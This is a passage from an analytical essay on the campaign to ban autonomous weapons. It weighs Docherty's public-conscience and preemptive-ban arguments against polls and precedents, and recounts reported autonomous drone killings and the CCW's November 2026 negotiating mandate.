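To find out what the public conscience dictates, Docherty looks at public opinion and the positions of governments, building on the work of the jurist Theodor Meron. *Heed the Call* cites four polls. The largest is the 2017 poll in Ipsos' *Three in Ten Americans Support Using Autonomous Weapons*. Another is the 2015 survey by the Open Roboethics initiative, described in Robohub's *Global majority want autonomous weapons banned*. Volunteers translated the survey questions into 14 languages, but the organizers acknowledged that they did not have representative numbers from all 54 countries in the survey.

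Human Rights Watch then commissioned a follow-up poll, which Ipsos published as *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use* (2019), and the campaign covered the result in a briefing for diplomats in Geneva. Human Rights Watch's *Europe Poll Supports Killer Robots Ban* (2019) later reported on a question about a ban, and Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) repeated the question about use.

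| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charli Carpenter, 2013 | US public | View of the "trend toward using" the weapons | 55% opposed |
| Open Roboethics, 2015 | Over 1,000 people, 54 countries | Development and use | 56% opposed |
| Ipsos, 2017 | 11,500 adults, 25 countries | Use, after a mention of the UN's review | 56% opposed, 24% not opposed |
| Belgian poll, 2018 | About 1,000 people | Should Belgium support a ban? | 60% yes, 23% no |
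| Ipsos, December 2018 | 18,795 adults, 26 countries | Use | 61% opposed, 22% in support |
| YouGov, October 2019 | Ten European countries, mostly 500–1,000 people each | Should your country work towards a ban? | 73% yes, 13% no |
| Ipsos, 2020–21 | 20,505 adults, 28 countries | Use | 61% opposed, 21% in support |

Opposition to use was fairly steady at about six in ten respondents, but it varied widely by country. In 2017, 60 percent of Indian and 47 percent of Chinese respondents supported using the weapons. In the 2018 poll, support was highest in India and Israel, both of which have resisted a treaty.

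The newest comparable survey further complicates the evidence on public opinion. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch asked 9,000 people in nine countries to rate statements from 1 to 7. Respondents in every country agreed strongly that machines should never decide about life and death without human control, with national averages from 5.49 in China to 6.17 in Germany. They also rated how appropriate it would be for an AI-controlled defense system to destroy enemy units without human intervention. This was the least popular of six military uses in every country, but only Britain's average, 3.89, fell below the midpoint of 4, while Taiwan's was 5.06.

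The wording explains some of this, because the system was defensive and the question mentioned no civilians. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2015 American experiment in which support was 41 percent when researchers presented the weapons as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives, and 61 percent when they presented them as more effective and as protection for US soldiers. Unfamiliarity also matters, since 934 of the 1,000 people in the 2026 British survey rated the general principle but only 767 rated the specific system. Jungherr and colleagues also found that a belief in AI's benefits to society predicted views of that system about four times as strongly as moral opposition did, so the polls partly measure how much people like AI.

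American polls from early 2026 show a similar split between principle and policy. In ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 57 percent of 2,200 adults rejected letting AI weapons decide on their own to kill, and 29 percent accepted it. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 49 percent of 1,976 adults favored researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, and 21 percent favored deployment. Docherty wants to ban development as well as use, so the 49 percent agree with her only in part.

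Docherty admits that polls are insufficient by themselves, because wording influences the answers and people may respond without moral reflection. She gives more weight to experts, who have thought about the question for longer. By mid-2018, more than 20 Nobel Peace laureates, 160 religious leaders and 3,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed statements against the weapons. However, these statements don't show how many people declined to sign. Some were also the campaign's own work. The Nobel Women's Initiative, which helped organize the laureates' letter, sat on the campaign's steering committee. Such commitments can also be withdrawn. *Heed the Call* cites Google's 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons, which the company dropped in February 2025.

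Government statements are better evidence of what states might accept as law. By April 2018, 26 states wanted a ban, more than 100 wanted a binding instrument, and nearly all the states that spoke at the CCW wanted to keep human control. Docherty treats a demand for human control as equivalent to a demand for a ban on weapons without it. But Wareham pointed out on the 2018 podcast that some states thought good programming or a legal review provided enough control. Governments also have strategic motives. The General Assembly's 2024 resolution expresses concern about regional stability and an arms race. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) presents the resolution as a sign of growing support for a treaty.

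Sparrow, who helped found a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, doubts that a poll or a panel of experts can measure conscience. He writes that no one can survey the whole world reliably, and that experts on new weapons often come from the countries developing them and have ties to their militaries. He distinguishes the "conscience of the public", a tally of opinions, from "the public conscience", the outcome of open debate in which people have to give each other reasons. This is a better definition, and under it the Geneva talks would count as evidence. But it includes no test for when a debate is over, and Sparrow does not claim that the debate over autonomous weapons has already led to their condemnation.

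### A reason to make new law

If the narrow reading is correct, Docherty's argument does not show that autonomous weapons are already illegal, but it does give states a reason to ban them, which is mostly how she uses it. She writes in *Heed the Call* that the clause "at a minimum" provides factors for states to consider, and she recommends that they negotiate a treaty. She told the GGE that the clause reveals "a gap in international law that needs to be filled", which implies that the clause has not already banned the weapons.

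She sometimes uses stronger language than this. In the same remarks she said the clause "requires" new technology to comply with humanity and conscience, and that autonomous weapons "would fail this test on both counts". A delegate could take this to mean that the weapons are unlawful today. That conclusion depends on the broad reading of the clause, which Docherty describes but does not defend against the alternatives.

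Docherty cites the CCW's 1995 protocol against blinding lasers as an example of conscience shaping a treaty, and she also offers it to negotiators as a model for a preemptive ban. At an ICRC meeting in 1991, the organization's lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck argued that states could restrict a weapon on policy grounds and should take particular account of the clause's criteria. Other speakers called weapons designed to blind "socially unacceptable". The ICRC then campaigned with photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, and states adopted the ban before the lasers came into general use.

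The case fits the weaker version of her argument well, because states wrote a protocol instead of relying on the clause to prohibit the lasers. It is less clear how much conscience contributed to the result. Docherty said on the podcast that governments also feared an arms race and wanted to protect peaceful uses of lasers. Campaigners could show the public what a blinded soldier looked like, whereas Scharre, on the same podcast, doubted that people would pressure governments over a weapon that still sounded like science fiction.

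## Meaningful human control and the case for a treaty

Campaigners say that a weapon left to search for hours without supervision lacks "meaningful human control". The phrase was coined by Richard Moyes, managing director of Article 36, an organization that works on weapons law and shares its name with the treaty article on weapons reviews. In his 2018 interview for the Future of Life Institute podcast, he explained that he wanted diplomats to discuss what people should do instead of what machines can do.

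Moyes started from two points that he expected everyone to accept: no government was proposing weapons without any human control, and a person who presses a button because of an instruction on a screen, without understanding the situation, doesn't really control the weapon. That left open how much the person has to understand. Moyes thought a commander should know roughly where and when the weapon will strike. Commanders have legal duties for each "attack", and if a single launch covers a whole region for a day, a commander makes one decision instead of the many that the law was meant to require.

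Docherty's 2018 definition of autonomous weapons already relied on the phrase "meaningful human control", and by 2022 she had explained it more fully. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic's *New Report Identifies More Effective Routes to Protecting Civilians, Avoiding Insecurity* (2022), which announced her report *An Agenda for Action*, says control requires technology that is understandable, predictable and constrained in space and time. Human Rights Watch told diplomats in May 2025 that control need not be absolute, but that people must exercise it at the time of the attack rather than long before it.

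Docherty gave her most detailed list in her Human Rights Watch statement to the GGE on September 1, 2026, when she defended a paragraph of the draft text that contained these components:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess whether the weapon's use meets legal obligations and ethical considerations
- limits on the type of target, the time, the area, the scale and the number of engagements
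- assurances that only a human can change the targets or the mission
- the ability to deactivate or neutralize the weapon

### One kilometer or 1,000

Three of the four components on this list barely distinguish Scharre's two missiles, one of which searches a kilometer for a minute and the other 1,000 kilometers for eight hours. Both can have a responsible chain of command, and engineers can prevent both from changing their own mission. The longer search even gives an operator hours instead of seconds to reconsider and deactivate the missile. That advantage disappears if the enemy jams the radio link, and jamming is one of the main reasons to want an autonomous weapon.

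Only the limits on time and area distinguish the two missiles, and Docherty gave no numbers for them. A government could set its limits at eight hours and 1,000 kilometers and say it had complied.

Scharre foresaw this difficulty because he had worked on the Pentagon's guidance. He found it hard to translate "humans should decide the targets" into limits on how long a weapon may loiter or how wide an area its sensors may cover. The right limits for tanks in a city would be wrong for ships on the high seas. His example is a US Navy version of the Tomahawk missile from the 1980s. A patrol aircraft would report a Soviet ship and a destroyer would fire, but the target would have moved by the time the missile arrived, so the missile flew a search pattern to find it. A person had chosen the target, yet the missile might hit another vessel. The Navy never used it in combat and eventually retired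 it. Whether the officer who fired it had meaningful control would have depended on how many other ships were nearby, which no designer could specify in advance.

Docherty said on the podcast that treaties usually settle technical definitions last. This is a reasonable reply, since the word "excessive" in the proportionality rule has no numerical threshold either, and armies still apply it. A treaty could require commanders to set limits for each attack. But Scharre also argued that vague rules tend to fail in wartime. In the Second World War, the line against gas was clear, and the European powers didn't use gas against each other on the battlefield. Their restraint about bombing cities collapsed after a German bomber strayed off course and hit London. Meaningful human control resembles the rule on bombing more than the rule on gas, because an enemy who recovers a wrecked drone may be unable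 to tell what its operator understood when launching it.

### The case for a preemptive ban

In the same 2018 interview, Docherty argued for banning autonomous weapons before any army had them. She said that once the weapons are in arsenals, dictators and rogue actors will inevitably get them and use them unlawfully. A ban on development and production would act earlier than limits on use and leave fewer weapons for these actors to acquire, even if they ignored both.

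This works better for weapons that need specialized factories. Toby Walsh, an AI professor on the same podcast, said that much the same algorithms let a car avoid pedestrians and a drone hunt combatants. The parts are also easy to get. Ruberry reported in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) that a Russian drone that killed three civilians in July 2026 ran on an Nvidia minicomputer, which is not on sale in Russia but is available through resale markets. A ban might therefore restrain established arms companies without stopping a group that assembles its own drones.

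Docherty also said that a ban creates a stigma that influences even countries outside the treaty. There is some evidence for this. The United States never joined the 1997 landmine treaty, but it has hardly used antipersonnel mines since 1991. But the stigma weakens when governments feel threatened. The United States approved sending such mines to Ukraine in 2024, and Lithuania, which borders Russia, left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025.

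Docherty answered those who would wait to see how the technology develops by invoking the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay if there is a significant risk of public harm. This is a good argument for acting early, but it doesn't show that a permanent ban is necessary. A moratorium would also be precautionary, and Christof Heyns had called for one in 2013, as Docherty reminded the GGE in her 2023 statement for Human Rights Watch.

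Some supporters of regulation would allow the weapons only away from civilians. Human Rights Watch responds that states fired cluster munitions into towns despite similar assurances. Scharre doubted that a ban was feasible, but he agreed that a geographic rule was unlikely to hold in combat. The objection to geographic rules is weaker against limits built into the weapon. If a drone carries fuel for ten minutes and a sensor that detects only radar signals, those limits apply wherever it is used, until someone refits it.

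### Where the precedents fit

Docherty's main precedent for a preemptive ban is the protocol on blinding lasers, which she said had not impeded civilian uses of lasers. China has cited the protocol too. But a blinding laser is a single device with one purpose, and armies lost little by giving it up because they had other ways to disable soldiers. That made it an easy case if Scharre is right that bans are more likely to succeed when a weapon seems horrible relative to its military value. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to drones, missiles and tanks, and it is valuable wherever communications fail.

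She cites landmines, chemical weapons and biological weapons for a different purpose, to show that governments have banned weapons partly because they feared losing control of them. Landmines are the closest parallel, since a mine also kills without anyone having chosen that victim. But a mine can lie in the ground for decades, whereas a designer can give a drone a timer and a recall signal. Gas drifts with the wind and germs spread from person to person, so the harm can keep growing after release. An autonomous weapon with an ordinary warhead explodes only once, but as with gas and germs, it is uncertain who will be hit.

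None of these three bans was preemptive either. Landmines had maimed people for decades before the treaty, but in 2018 the harm from autonomous weapons was still hypothetical. Scharre pointed out that great powers had driven most earlier attempts to ban weapons, usually because they feared a rival's advantage. Docherty accepted that security concerns had motivated the chemical weapons ban and said both kinds of motive applied to autonomous weapons.

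In *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), Docherty used older treaties more modestly, as models for particular parts of a new one. That use is easier to defend because a provision can be worth copying even if the weapons it was written for have little in common with autonomous weapons.

### From a ban to prohibitions and regulations

Docherty had moved beyond a simple ban well before 2026. The 2020 report already proposed combining prohibitions with positive obligations to keep human control over the weapons that remain legal. In her 2023 statement she welcomed growing agreement on this "two-tiered approach". The draft she defended in September 2026 had the same structure, although it did not prohibit weapons that target people.

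Docherty's conclusions in 2018 and 2026 are compatible, because the regulations cover weapons that her earlier definition left out. She now asks for more in one respect than she did in 2018, because the prohibition on targeting people would apply even to a weapon under meaningful human control.

The reasoning is harder to reconcile. Docherty rejected regulation in 2018 because users would not follow the rules, and a dictator who would ignore a rule about deserts would presumably ignore a time limit too. She could reasonably say that imperfect rules are better than none for weapons that states will not give up, but people who favored regulation in 2018 could have made the same argument.

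A ban on weapons that target people has a practical advantage over a standard of human control, since investigators can examine what a weapon's software is programmed to detect. Some cases would still be difficult, because a weapon designed to attack military vehicles also kills the people inside them. Whether such a weapon "targets people" depends on how negotiators define the term.

### The first reported killings

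The word "preemptive" is accurate only if the weapons are not yet in use. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes two incidents that suggest they already are. In the earlier one, around 2024, ten Ukrainian drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. The evidence for this attack is thin. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) attributes the account to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the company that made the drones. He described a one-off test in which the drones flew to the front line, switched to a "Terminator" mode and attacked whatever they detected in a set area. He said drones with human pilots later found a couple of dead Russian soldiers.

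In the other incident, on July 6, 2026, a drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, according to a New York Times report relayed by The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators, who work for one side in the war, examined the wreckage and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. But the drone hit a wall on its way to the station, so the deaths may be better evidence of how it flies than of how it chooses targets.

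If either account is correct, states can no longer ban autonomous weapons before their first use, but they could still act before the weapons become common. Activists told the Associated Press that armies had used such drones only in select instances, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Docherty said in 2018 that "once they come into existence it's too late", which now looks like an overstatement. Her own work on cluster munitions contributed to a ban on a weapon that armies had used for decades. The killings weaken the comparison with blinding lasers, but they also begin to provide the evidence of actual harm that Scharre thought the campaign lacked.

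### The case for leaving the CCW

Docherty's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* came out shortly before the CCW's December 2021 review conference, which ended without a mandate to negotiate. A year later, in *An Agenda for Action*, she argued that states should take the subject to another forum. Her main reason was the consensus rule, which India and Russia in particular had used over the previous year to block negotiations. They had also tried to keep non-governmental organizations out of the discussions.

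Docherty offered two routes to a treaty. Willing states could negotiate independently of the UN, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions, or the UN General Assembly could start the process, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The International Human Rights Clinic lists four features that helped such negotiations produce strong treaties quickly: a common purpose, decisions by vote, clear and ambitious deadlines, and openness to all who want to take part.

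States finished negotiating the nuclear ban treaty in 2017, less than a year after the General Assembly voted to begin, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would bind many countries that have no such weapons, but it might not include the United States, Russia, China, India or Israel, all of which Docherty's report identified as investing heavily in the technology.

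She replied in 2023 that a treaty can influence states that haven't joined, by setting norms and stigmatizing the weapons. This probably has some effect on governments that care about their reputation or fight alongside allies who have joined. It is unlikely to persuade Russia while Russia is testing the weapons in a war. Keeping the negotiations in the CCW would not bind Russia either, because each state chooses which CCW protocols to accept. The advantage of the CCW is that the military powers help write the text and may then be more willing to accept it.

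In September 2026 Docherty asked the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to adopt a mandate for negotiations at their review conference in November. She did not insist that negotiations move outside the CCW.

### The decision of November 21, 2026

Before the conference opened, 50 states wanted an expert group to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year, according to a Guardian report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Russia, the United States and Israel were among those opposed to a timetable for binding rules, and the US largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls. Midway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign published a count of supporters, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

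*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text shrank. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that favors a treaty. A majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, other delegations had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still called on states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 the draft contained neither.

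The 128 parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years, but left open whether it will be legally binding. This is a small advance, because the previous mandate was to formulate "elements of an instrument" and the group may now work on the instrument itself. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the conference president, Julien Thoni, said the process should determine which weapons the law forbids and which it can regulate. This division is close to the structure Docherty supports, but the agreed mandate no longer mentions it.

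Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", but acknowledged that it could also be viewed pessimistically. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch found it "disappointing". Løvold concluded that states serious about rules would have to pursue them elsewhere, as Docherty had proposed in 2022. The 98 states in the campaign's count are just over half of the UN's 193 members, but supporting a treaty in Geneva doesn't commit them to negotiating one without the military powers.
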